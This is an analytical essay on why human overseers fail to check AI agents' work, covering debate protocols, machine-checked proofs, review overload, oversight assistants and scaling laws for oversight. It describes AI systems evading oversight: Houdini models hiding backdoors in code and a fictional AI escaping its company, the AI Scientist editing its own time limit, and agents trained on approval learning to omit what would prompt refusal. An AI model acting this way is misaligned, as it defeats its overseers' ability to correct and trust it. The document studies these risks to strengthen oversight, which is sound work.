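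Stability limits how much the conclusion depends on small errors. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ should be small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4. If nine of ten load tests fail, the claim that most of them fail has a ρ of 2.25. The claim that all 1,024 functions are sound has a ρ of 1,024, because one wrong answer overturns it.

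When the only available argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it even if it is correct. Rejecting a correct argument is safer than accepting a wrong one, but this affects assurances that a whole system is free of faults, which overseers often want. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a prover could support such a claim with overlapping tests, so that it doesn't depend on any single test. They also raise the possibility of reserving machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims, where every step matters.

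The reward for honesty shrinks with each level of the debate. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, developers would need on the order of a thousand debates to get a useful training signal. The bound on the estimator's computation also grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. That factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so the prover can offer only a few at a time.

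The results hold on average over many questions, provided the person judges the final claim correctly. The proof that a good estimator exists builds one step by step using the right answers, which nobody would have in practice, so training would have to find such an estimator by other means. The main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error in the definition of stability, which the July 2026 revision corrects.

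In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving's post introducing the protocol, Barnes praised the formal work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The main question is how many important decisions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect arguments to be stable where many uncertain pieces of evidence support the same conclusion, as in empirical science and law, but they leave open how often this happens in messy real debates.

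Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried training language models under these rules. They used two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one as prover and one as estimator, on multiple-choice questions about long passages, with stronger models standing in for the human judge. They report that training did not produce truthful reasoning, and that the systems instead settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing. They conclude that ordinary training may not produce honesty even when the rewards favour it in theory, and they argue that the models' small size does not fully explain the result. But experiments on models with about a billion parameters are a weak test of a method for supervising very capable ones. Even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability.

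## Several gaps at once, and the cost of the wrong remedy

The agent's message about the login fault leaves the chief executive with all three gaps. Researchers have mostly tested remedies on one gap at a time, but a remedy for one gap can create another.

### How closing one gap opens another

The agent can avoid the concept by writing "logins will fail at peak hours", but this replaces the chief executive's conceptual gap with an evidential one, because the sentence combines two claims. The first is that the code contains a race condition, and the second is that the race condition will log customers out when the site is busy. If the agent is 90% sure of the first claim, and 70% sure of the second if the first is true, it should be only 63% sure of the sentence. An engineer who reads the code and confirms the race condition has confirmed only the first claim, but the chief executive may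 take the engineer's report as support for both.

This is often a good exchange. Like the operator in Tong's warehouse, she can compare a prediction about failed logins with what happens. She couldn't check a statement about code this way. A trial that floods a copy of the system with logins also tests the whole sentence at once.

Stating a premise can expose a missing concept. Suppose the agent adds that it expects ten times the usual traffic during the sale, and the chief executive knows that five times is more likely. She would probably expect half as many failures as the agent does, but the right figure is a quarter. A collision happens when two logins arrive close together, so the number of collisions grows with the square of the traffic. If "close" means within a hundredth of a second, one login per second produces about 36 collisions an hour, and one every two seconds produces about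 nine. She was right about the premise but needed the concept to draw the right conclusion. If the agent does the calculation for her, she has to trust it.

She can learn the concept without learning how likely the fault is. The agent could give the same lesson to the owner of a system without the fault, so even a clear lesson is not evidence that her system has it.

### What the wrong remedy costs

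Suppose, as before, that the shutdown costs $10,000 and a failure costs $50,000, that traffic is certain to be heavy, and that one system in ten like the chief executive's has the fault. She already understands race conditions and needs someone to check the code. If the agent instead gives her a lesson that convinces her, she approves the shutdown and loses $10,000. If she had refused, she would have lost $5,000 on average, so the lesson leaves her worse off than no help at all. If she had paid a reliable engineer $1,000 to look for the fault, she would have lost $2,000 on average, made up of the fee and a one-in-ten chance of needing the shutdown.

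| What she lacks | What would help | Wrong remedy | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept | Paired cases, then a test on new ones | Raw server logs | She sees a thousand successful logins and is reassured, whatever their timing. |
| The concept | The same | A signed report of the fault | She believes the report but can't tell when the fault matters. |
| The evidence | An independent check | A lesson | She understands the fault better and may feel surer of it, but has learned nothing about her code. |
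| The evidence | The same | A list of assumptions | She can judge each assumption but still has only the agent's word for the fault. |
| A premise | One sentence stating it | Proof that the agent is honest | She trusts the agent more and asks it fewer questions. |
| A premise | The same | A second engineer's review | The engineer confirms the fault again, and nobody looks at the sales calendar. |

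Even perfect proof of the agent's honesty can mislead the overseer. Suppose a flawless lie detector shows that the agent believes everything it wrote. The agent believes that next week will be busy because nobody has told it that the company postponed the sale. Every remedy in the table gives her something true and relevant, so she may be satisfied without noticing that she got the wrong one.

### An order of diagnosis

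The three-question test starts with the concept, because nobody can check a claim they don't understand. The remedies can go in a different order, because some are much quicker than others and more likely to settle the request. Suppose hearing the agent's premises takes five minutes and shows in three requests out of ten that the action is a mistake. An engineer's check takes four hours and rules out the fault half the time. The chief executive and the engineer then spend an average of 173 minutes per request if she starts with the premises, and 243 if she starts with the check. A lesson rarely settles a request by itself, so it can usually wait.

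This suggests the following order:

1. Ask the agent what would make the action a mistake, and judge the premises that she knows about.
2. Ask for the consequences in terms she can observe, such as failed logins per hour.
3. Have someone independent check the fault, and also the step from the fault to those consequences.
4. Take a lesson if she still can't decide some of the cases that matter, or if the concept will come up again.

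If the agent's argument changes along the way, she should ask for its premises again, because the new argument may have new ones.

The order can fail in several ways. The overseer may misjudge a premise because she lacks the concept, as she did with the sale, and refuse too early. Before refusing, she should give the agent or an engineer her corrected figure and ask how the consequences change. She may also never ask for a lesson, because someone unaware of a distinction won't notice that a case is undecided, so somebody else has to test her with varied cases. The agent also supplies both the premises and the plain description, so a dishonest agent can end the inquiry early.

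Following this order also takes time. If the fault might be exposing customers' passwords tonight, four hours of checking could do more harm than the shutdown. In that case she should choose the action that is easier to undo, which here is switching off the logins.

### Help aimed at the missing piece

A system could also diagnose the gap from what the person does. *Fix the Mind, Not the Move* (Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, SENSEI. One example is a novice cook who puts a raw egg in the microwave. An assistant that tells the cook to use a pot prevents one accident, but if it explains that pressure builds up inside a sealed shell, the cook will also know to pierce a potato before microwaving it.

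SENSEI starts from an expert's knowledge of a task, divided into blocks such as what an action requires and what it causes. It compares the person's sequence of actions with the expert's. One neural network picks out the blocks that could explain the difference, and another predicts what the person believes instead.

SENSEI was trained on simulated students with one misconception each and tested on students with two or three. In a simulated kitchen, it found 83% of the gaps, and 65% of its diagnoses were right. In a simulated rover mission, the figures were 73% and 46%. GPT-5.2, working from written instructions without special training, found 28% of the gaps in the kitchen. To handle several gaps, SENSEI needed a training step that blended the behaviour of two students with different misconceptions. Without that step, the share of gaps it found in a breakfast-cooking task fell from 76% to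 22%.

The researchers then tested SENSEI on 20 people playing a soup-cooking game. They gave each of four groups two gaps, mostly by withholding instructions, such as how to open a locked door or that tomatoes need careful handling. The players tried the task, read SENSEI's tips and tried again. SENSEI identified 89.5% of the gaps, and 55.5% of its diagnoses were right. The overlap between the players' steps and the expert's, where 1 means the same steps, rose from 0.736 to 0.844.

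Every player got the tips, so practice alone may explain some of the improvement. The paper's claim to have corrected 90% of misconceptions is based on the share that SENSEI diagnosed, not on a measure of what players knew afterwards. The gaps were closer to unstated premises than to missing concepts, because one sentence could close each of them. The study therefore supports telling people the fact they lack, but it is weak evidence that a system can find and teach a missing concept.

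The players received an average of 1.90 helpful and 1.64 unhelpful tips per session, and still rated the system's helpfulness 4.27 out of 5. An unneeded tip takes a few seconds of a player's time, but an overseer who keeps reading things she already knows may start to skip them. With a stricter setting in the simulations, more than 80% of SENSEI's diagnoses were correct, but it found only about 60% of the gaps.

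SENSEI also treats the expert as correct, which Hiranaka and colleagues warn could penalise valid alternative strategies. A system like this might also mistake a chief executive's different priorities for ignorance. The risk is greater if the agent's own recommendations stand in for the expert's, because every disagreement would then look like a gap to correct.

### Proofs that computers can check

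The three gaps are easiest to tell apart in machine-written mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier steps, definitions and a few axioms, the statements a proof starts from. A finished Lean proof therefore has no unstated premises, and anyone with enough computing power can check it without trusting its author. But the reader may still not understand it.

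On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released only Lean code, about 17 million lines, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

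Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). So within two days mathematicians knew every premise and had strong evidence that every step was valid, but nobody could yet explain the proof. Alpöge said he was presenting it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

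Someone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true can do without that explanation, but still needs to understand what the theorem states. The kernel confirms that the code proves a formal statement, and a person has to judge whether that statement means what everyone takes it to mean. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved that exact statement.

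The same approach could apply to software, which was Lean's original purpose. Suppose the agent repairs the login code and gives the chief executive a Lean proof that the code never logs a customer out by mistake. If the formal statement describes logins as a list that the program handles one at a time, it assumes that two logins never happen at once, so the proof can be valid and the race condition can still occur. The premise is stated in full, but the chief executive would see nothing wrong with it. An engineer would notice the problem by reading only the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

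### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians faced these problems on a large scale when OpenAI released *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* on 6 October 2026, along with 722 manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. The manuscripts cover 372 problems or groups of related results, out of about 4,000 problems OpenAI gave the model. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

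One of the formalized results concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. The manuscript proves the weaker claim that none has a real part above 7/8. The written proof takes 199 pages, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the zeta function, so Leech and colleagues saw little room for a misleading statement. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since unpacked the argument. Specialists can therefore understand this proof as well as check it.

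Other manuscripts require readers to take more on trust. One is about whether any algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. Its proof depends on two other new results from the same release, which Leech and colleagues described as unconfirmed. The manuscript states these premises, but the evidence for them is missing.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours of releasing 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI revised 14 others. Accounts differ on who found the error. OpenAI credited an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while the Argentine news site Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos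 de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

Mathematicians have disagreed about the rest. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but worries about the proofs without Lean verification. Michael Douglas of Harvard called the release the start of a new era. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the texts as AI slop, whereas Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he read cited other work better. Infobae also reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 number theory manuscripts and found seven of interest and only one with a Lean proof. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a colleague recounts that an experienced mathematician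 found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

On 12 November, Buzzard published four questions to ask of any machine-written Lean proof. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the formal statement? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? In a summary of the post, Torres notes that nobody had yet run the relevant tests on many of OpenAI's October results.

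A Lean proof can also make readers trust a written argument that it doesn't support. Torres describes a preprint by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The preprint shows that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one, so a reader who has studied the written proof has understood a different argument from the one Lean checked.

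### Approval without better judgement

An explanation can also gain an overseer's approval without closing any gap. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people do tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

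Approval can rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose the chief executive receives 100 requests, 70 of them sound and 30 mistaken.

| | Sound requests approved | Mistaken requests approved | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 42 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 63 |
| With explanations | 56 of 70 | 23 of 30 | 63 |

She is right as often with explanations as without them, but with them she approves more than twice as many mistaken requests. Without explanations, she is twice as likely to approve a sound request as a mistaken one. With them, she approves 80% of the sound requests and 77% of the mistaken ones, so her approval hardly depends on whether the request is sound. If mistaken approvals do more harm than mistaken refusals, the explanations have made her a worse overseer.

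Explanations can reduce this overreliance when they make the answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Their reliance on wrong answers depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much they stood to earn. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against the gain. For the login fault, the agent should therefore point to the few lines where two logins collide and give the engineer a way to reproduce the collision, instead of writing a longer case for the shutdown.

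An agent may also be far more persuasive than the people an overseer is used to. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. A decision to donate has no correct answer, so the donation result measures influence rather than accuracy. An agent with that much influence could get more of its requests approved, whether they are sound or mistaken.

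Designers can test for this by planting mistaken requests among the real ones and having the chief executive judge some of each kind with an explanation and some without. If she approves more of both kinds when she has an explanation, the explanations are persuading her without helping her spot mistakes. Overall approval rates and overseers' ratings of how helpful the explanations were can't show this.

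## How each gap changes as AI systems become more capable

So far the chief executive has had to judge one request about one fault. A more capable agent would work longer without her, send her more requests and find faults that fewer people can explain. All three gaps could widen, but probably at different speeds, because better AI does not speed up reading evidence, stating premises and learning concepts equally. Researchers have measured how much code agents now produce and how closely people review it, but most claims about how premises and concepts will change are still arguments without measurements to support them.

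### More evidence, the same reading speed

An AI system's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for a task that the system completes half the time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It also found that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024.

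These numbers are less exact than they look. Even after METR enlarged its set of tasks, only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. METR may also publish results late or skip a model, so the tracker can't show how capable the newest systems are.

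A time horizon measures how hard a task is. It doesn't directly measure how much evidence an agent leaves behind, but longer jobs usually leave longer records. Suppose the record of one job runs to 200,000 words. At 250 words a minute, the chief executive would need more than 13 hours to read it. If records doubled in length every four months, then a year later she would need more than 100 hours to read the record of one job.

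The effect on reviewers is already measurable. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code that colleagues can review before it takes effect. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold.

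| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Only a silent approval by a person | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

If these percentages and the 3.1-fold growth start from about the same date, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold, while the number that a person commented on rose by about two-thirds, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and roughly doubled the number they approved without comment.

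He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The company undid a slightly smaller share of its changes than before, and developers did not open extra bug fixes after AI-written changes. But a fault like the race condition would not show up in these measures until the site got busy. The company had also paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so its output probably grew more than most companies' would.

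Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a similar pattern in the public AI projects of 224 organisations. A second person still reviewed about 80% of changes with no detectable AI use, as in early 2024. But by June 2026, reviewers were writing only 46% as many comments per thousand lines on those changes, and 36% as many on changes with detectable AI use. The median regular contributor was also submitting 183% more code. These figures come from different groupings of contributors, but together they suggest that reviewers write about as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code.

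The remedies for an evidential gap can keep working as the amount of evidence grows. Ten engineers can read ten parts of a codebase at once, a random sample need be no larger for ten million claims than for ten thousand, and a proof checker can check millions of lines that nobody will read. However, sampling is still likely to miss a single decisive flaw, and dividing the work does not help with evidence that exists only in an agent's weights. A more capable model has presumably learned more that it cannot cite, though that is conjecture.

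### Oversight as a question of cost

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues that the more central problem in oversight is a system that takes too many actions for people to judge each one, even though they could judge any of them given enough time. He thinks discussions of oversight tend to focus instead on a powerful system whose actions are too subtle for anyone to understand.

Judging an action is also easier than choosing it. If an agent adds a feature to the login system, an engineer can read the code, the tests and the record of the agent's work. She can judge how good the agent's approach is without knowing the best way to build the feature.

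When an action is so subtle that checking it would use up a project's entire budget, it makes no practical difference whether an engineer with unlimited time could understand it. But Shlegeris expects much of the risk to come from early systems that aren't much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that such a system could take a dangerous action that would go undetected even if the whole budget were spent checking it, but quite plausible that its actions could be too subtle to catch with the share of the budget each one gets.

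So overseers have to choose where to spend their time. Suppose an engineer has 100 hours a month to check 1,000 requests, or six minutes each. If she can tell which 40 matter most, she can spend two hours on each of those and still have just over a minute for each of the others. She also has to work quickly, because an agent does no work while it waits for approval, and a check finished after the sale is no use to the chief executive.

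The review figures fit this view, because the reviewers were professional engineers and the volume of changes grew faster than the number of reviewers. The figures don't settle the matter, since a reviewer who approves a change without comment may have run out of time or failed to understand it. If Shlegeris is right, though, much of the growth in the evidential gap comes from the increasing effort that checking requires, and making checking easier would narrow the gap.

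### Oversight assistants

AI systems could do some of the checking. *The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and proposes that an independent agent review every change, with people stepping in only when an agent reports that it is unsure or when a change exceeds a set level of risk.

The case for specialised oversight assistants rests on problems being easier to confirm than to find. Finding a prompt that makes a chatbot give dangerous advice may take an enormous number of attempts, but confirming that the advice is dangerous is much easier. Developers can therefore reward an assistant automatically for each success and train it on far more cases than people could label. The assistant only has to be better than people at this one job, so it can be much smaller than the system it examines. In 2024, for example, Choi and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to describe what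 makes individual neurons in a language model respond. Its descriptions predicted the neurons' activity better than those of GPT-4, a much larger general-purpose model.

One objection is that the chief executive now has to trust the assistant instead of the agent. This is less of a problem when an engineer can check what the assistant reports. For example, if the assistant finds two logins that collide and supplies the steps to reproduce the collision, an engineer can run those steps without having to trust the assistant. But if it reports that the code is sound, there are no such steps to run, so the chief executive still has to trust it.

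Designers can learn how much to trust a clean report by planting faults in code and counting how many the assistant finds. If it finds 95 out of 100 and never raises a false alarm, a clean report is 20 times more probable from sound code than from faulty code. That figure holds only for faults like the planted ones. A second assistant helps if it tends to miss different faults. Two assistants that each miss one fault in ten would together miss one in a hundred if their misses were independent, but one in ten if they missed the same faults. Shared misses are a real risk when both assistants are copies of one model.

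Training the agent can also make the assistant less effective. If developers penalise the agent whenever the assistant finds a problem, the agent may learn to do better work or to leave problems that the assistant can't find. Using the assistant only for audits, and not in training, reduces this risk but gives up much of what it could contribute.

Bodkin and colleagues do not accept AI review as a replacement for human understanding until someone has shown that it is adequate. "Approval of AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless", they write. This claim is too strong for a single decision, since a chief executive can decide well on the word of a competent engineer. It is more persuasive for a whole organisation, where somebody has to be able to tell whether the AI assistants still work.

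### Premises in longer plans

An agent that works for two days makes more choices on its own than one that works for ten minutes, so it relies on more assumptions that the overseer has never heard. Even if she would accept nearly all of them, the chance that she would reject at least one grows as the assumptions add up.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) use "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks an agent to do and what it does. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, they point out that an agent's work may contain assumptions, shortcuts and substitutions that are invisible in the final result. One of their examples is the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's research system. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster. An overseer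 who saw only the results would not learn that the agent had treated the limit as something it could change.

In a long job, a wrong assumption wastes more work if the agent makes it early. Suppose an agent starts a 16-hour rewrite on the assumption that the company wants to keep its old password system, and the chief executive would have said no if asked. If she learns of the assumption only at the end, all 16 hours may be wasted. If the agent reports its new assumptions every four hours, at most four hours of work are lost. Regular reports also help because an agent often can't tell what is ambiguous until it has started work.

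A more capable agent might also need to tell her less. It could infer from her earlier answers that she knows the sales calendar but not the code, and begin with the one premise about sales that would change her decision. It could then make more assumptions without giving her much more to read. But an agent that can predict what she doesn't know can also predict which omissions she won't notice, and training it on approval rewards it for leaving out whatever would make her refuse. Rewarding useful questions has the opposite effect, as it did for the open model that Trinh and colleagues trained to ask about missing information. She also can't rely on finding the premises in the agent's written reasoning, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its model's reasoning had become less monitorable.

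One experiment suggests that greater capability alone does not make up for a missing instruction. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as safety monitors on a task that a 20-line program could do optimally. On average, the models fell 39.1 points short of the best achievable accuracy. The study found no link between a model's general capability and the size of its shortfall, though nine models are too few to reveal anything except a strong link. When seven of the models received a procedure that set out what to compare, their average accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which removed 61% of the shortfall. The researchers could not explain the rest. An AI monitor that lacks an instruction is only a rough parallel to a person who hasn't heard a premise.

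Passi and Singh argue that an agent that works correctly most of the time can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent. If the chief executive receives ten requests a week, she meets a mistake about once a week when one in ten is mistaken, but only about once every two years when one in a thousand is. By then she may have stopped asking what would make the action wrong. Planting mistakes among the requests would keep her in practice, and would take about the same effort however good the agent is.

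### Concepts and the speed of learning

Ten people can split the work of reading a log, but everyone who needs to understand race conditions has to learn the concept themselves. Even at the grandmasters' pace of about 90 minutes per concept, a chief executive with three hours a week to spare would learn only two concepts a week, however capable the agent became.

An overseer won't need a new concept for every request, since some concepts, such as race conditions, will come up again. The number she has to learn should therefore grow more slowly than the number of requests. But a very capable agent's most useful discoveries may rest on ideas nobody has taught before.

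The chief executive can still leave a decision to an engineer who has the concept, as long as the engineer's understanding is independent of the agent. If the engineer learned about the fault from the agent's explanation and can't test that explanation, she is indirectly trusting the agent.

Using AI may also weaken overseers' grasp of concepts they already have. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood its concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they were not significantly faster. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". That is one person's account, but he works at one of the companies building the most capable agents.

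In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) generalise from such evidence. They start from an irony of automation described by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make this worse by producing material faster than people can review it and by asking for approval so often that people stop paying attention. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation or short studies of chatbots.

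More capable AI could also be a better teacher. An agent could track which cases the chief executive got wrong, choose her next example accordingly, and teach her whenever she had ten minutes free. The evidence so far comes from small studies, such as the grandmasters' lessons and the tutoring guidance that GPT-4o extracted from experts' replies. Faster teaching might also not be enough. If better lessons cut the time per concept from 90 minutes to 30, she could learn three times as many concepts in the same time. But if the number of new concepts doubled every four months, it would also triple in a little over six months, cancelling the gain.

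Bodkin and colleagues propose a test of whether staff at an AI laboratory still understand its research. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and question the people responsible, who could not use AI to analyse the work or compose their answers. Each important aspect would need at least one person who could explain it. Otherwise, the laboratory would have to pause any release that depended on the work until somebody could. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. As far as Bodkin and colleagues know, nobody has tried such an audit at a leading laboratory. The rules excuse staff from explaining why a trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field understands this, so a team could pass without understanding the behaviour of the AI system it had built.

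### Reasoning that nobody could follow

Better teaching would not help if people were incapable of following the reasoning at all. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (April 2026), Tony Rost argues that this would normally be the case with a system far more capable than any person or institution across a broad range of fields. He calls this difference radical capability asymmetry.

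Rost uses a court case to illustrate the difference between hidden and incomprehensible reasoning. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges continue using COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, although its developer kept its workings secret. The tool was a simple statistical model that people could have understood if they had been able to see how it worked. Rost expects people to be unable to follow a superintelligent system's reasoning even with full access to it, because if the system's advantage comes from thinking that people cannot do, limiting it to reasoning they can follow would remove that advantage.

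Overseers might then judge the system by its results, as legislators judge central banks partly by inflation. Rost doubts this would work for long. A far more capable system could anticipate and shape the measures, and it might be the only party able to tell whether they still reflected what people cared about.

Rost supports the claim with argument and historical comparison, but there are several reasons to doubt how widely it applies. One is that he calls an asymmetry radical once overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the usual checks to work. It is then almost true by definition that those checks fail under radical asymmetry. The open question is whether any real system will become that hard to evaluate, and in which fields.

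People can also judge some answers without following how anyone found them. Someone who could never find the factors of a very large number can check them by multiplying. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is another example. Specialists have also worked through the machine's argument for the weaker result about the zeta function, so people can understand at least some reasoning that was new to them. But decisions about a company or a country can seldom be checked this way, and the results of some appear only after decades.

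It may also be possible to break difficult reasoning into steps that people can follow. But the obfuscated arguments problem shows that an argument can consist of simple steps and still be too long for an overseer to check, which raises Shlegeris's question of cost again. How far Rost's claim holds therefore depends on how often a sound decision has a justification short enough for a person to examine.

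Rost considers only a single system, and he allows that the analysis might change if several systems with different objectives checked one another. He also acknowledges that technical research is moving fast enough to make some of the failures he describes out of date.

### Scaling laws for oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the difference in capability grows. They had language models play games in which a "Houdini" tries to defeat oversight and a "Guard" tries to stop the Houdini. They then gave each model an Elo rating in each role. In this system, which comes from chess, a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in 11. The researchers' stand-in for general ability was each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

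Engels and colleagues assume that a model's skill at a game is flat until it is capable enough to play at all, rises linearly with general ability, and levels off once it has mastered the game. For oversight, it matters whether the skill of the overseer, called the Guard, rises faster with general ability than its opponent's. In the debate game, where the Guard is the judge, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not. In Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, both sides improved with ability, and the Guards improved faster.

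In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malicious behaviour in a program and the Guard has to spot it. As models became more capable, Houdinis improved faster than Guards, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Among backdoors that worked, those from more capable models were no harder to detect.

The researchers also considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage in some game over a Houdini of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in the game. If the Houdini is 800 points higher in general ability, a Guard supervising it directly is 400 points behind and wins 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points each, every Guard has a 200-point lead and wins 76% of the time. The chain succeeds only if all four win, which happens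 33% of the time. A fifth step would slightly lower that chance. If the Guard had no advantage at equal ability, direct supervision would be best.

Engels and colleagues then estimated the chance that oversight succeeds in each of their games, using the best number of steps, when the strongest system is 400 points more capable than the first Guard.

| Game | Chance of success | What the Guard lacks |
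|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | The debaters' source text or their knowledge, depending on the questions |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Knowledge of who has the hidden role |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Comments in the code and knowledge of where the backdoor is |
| Wargames, in which a fictional AI tries to escape its company | 9.4% | A full view of the AI's actions |

In debate, a judge would be right half the time by guessing, which makes that figure look much better than the others. The estimates also rely on linear extrapolation from simple games, and the models deceived because the researchers told them to. Many of the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the systems now in use are far more capable.

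The games provide little evidence about which gap causes the failures. Mafia and Wargames mainly test an evidential gap, because the Guard can't see what the other side knows or does. In Backdoor Code the Guard can read the whole program, so the difficulty is recognising what it sees, though the models already have the programming concepts involved. No game includes a premise that the Guard would have rejected if the other side had mentioned it. All the Guards were AI systems, so the results don't show how quickly a person learns a concept or how many pages she can read. Every Houdini was also an opponent, so the games don't cover honest agents, which can leave all three gaps open too.

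Studies that use AI models in place of human judges may mislead. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, people corrected their judgements after a debate, but weaker AI models did not. The researchers kept the debater the same, so they could attribute the difference to the judges. A scaling law for AI judges might therefore underestimate human overseers in some respects, and it surely overestimates them in others, such as reading speed.

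Other recent experiments suggest that the best method of oversight depends on how far behind the overseer is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement together, step by step. With this procedure, the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate, whereas two groups of stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The comparison used only one pair of advisers. The procedure is also risky for an overseer who falls far behind, because the advisers could agree on something false.

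Elasky and colleagues found that adding a critic improved a weaker model's judgements in the three most capable of the five pairings they tested. In the other two, judges checked claims much less often once they had a critic's argument to read. More capable AI may therefore make critics more useful, but only if the overseer keeps checking claims.

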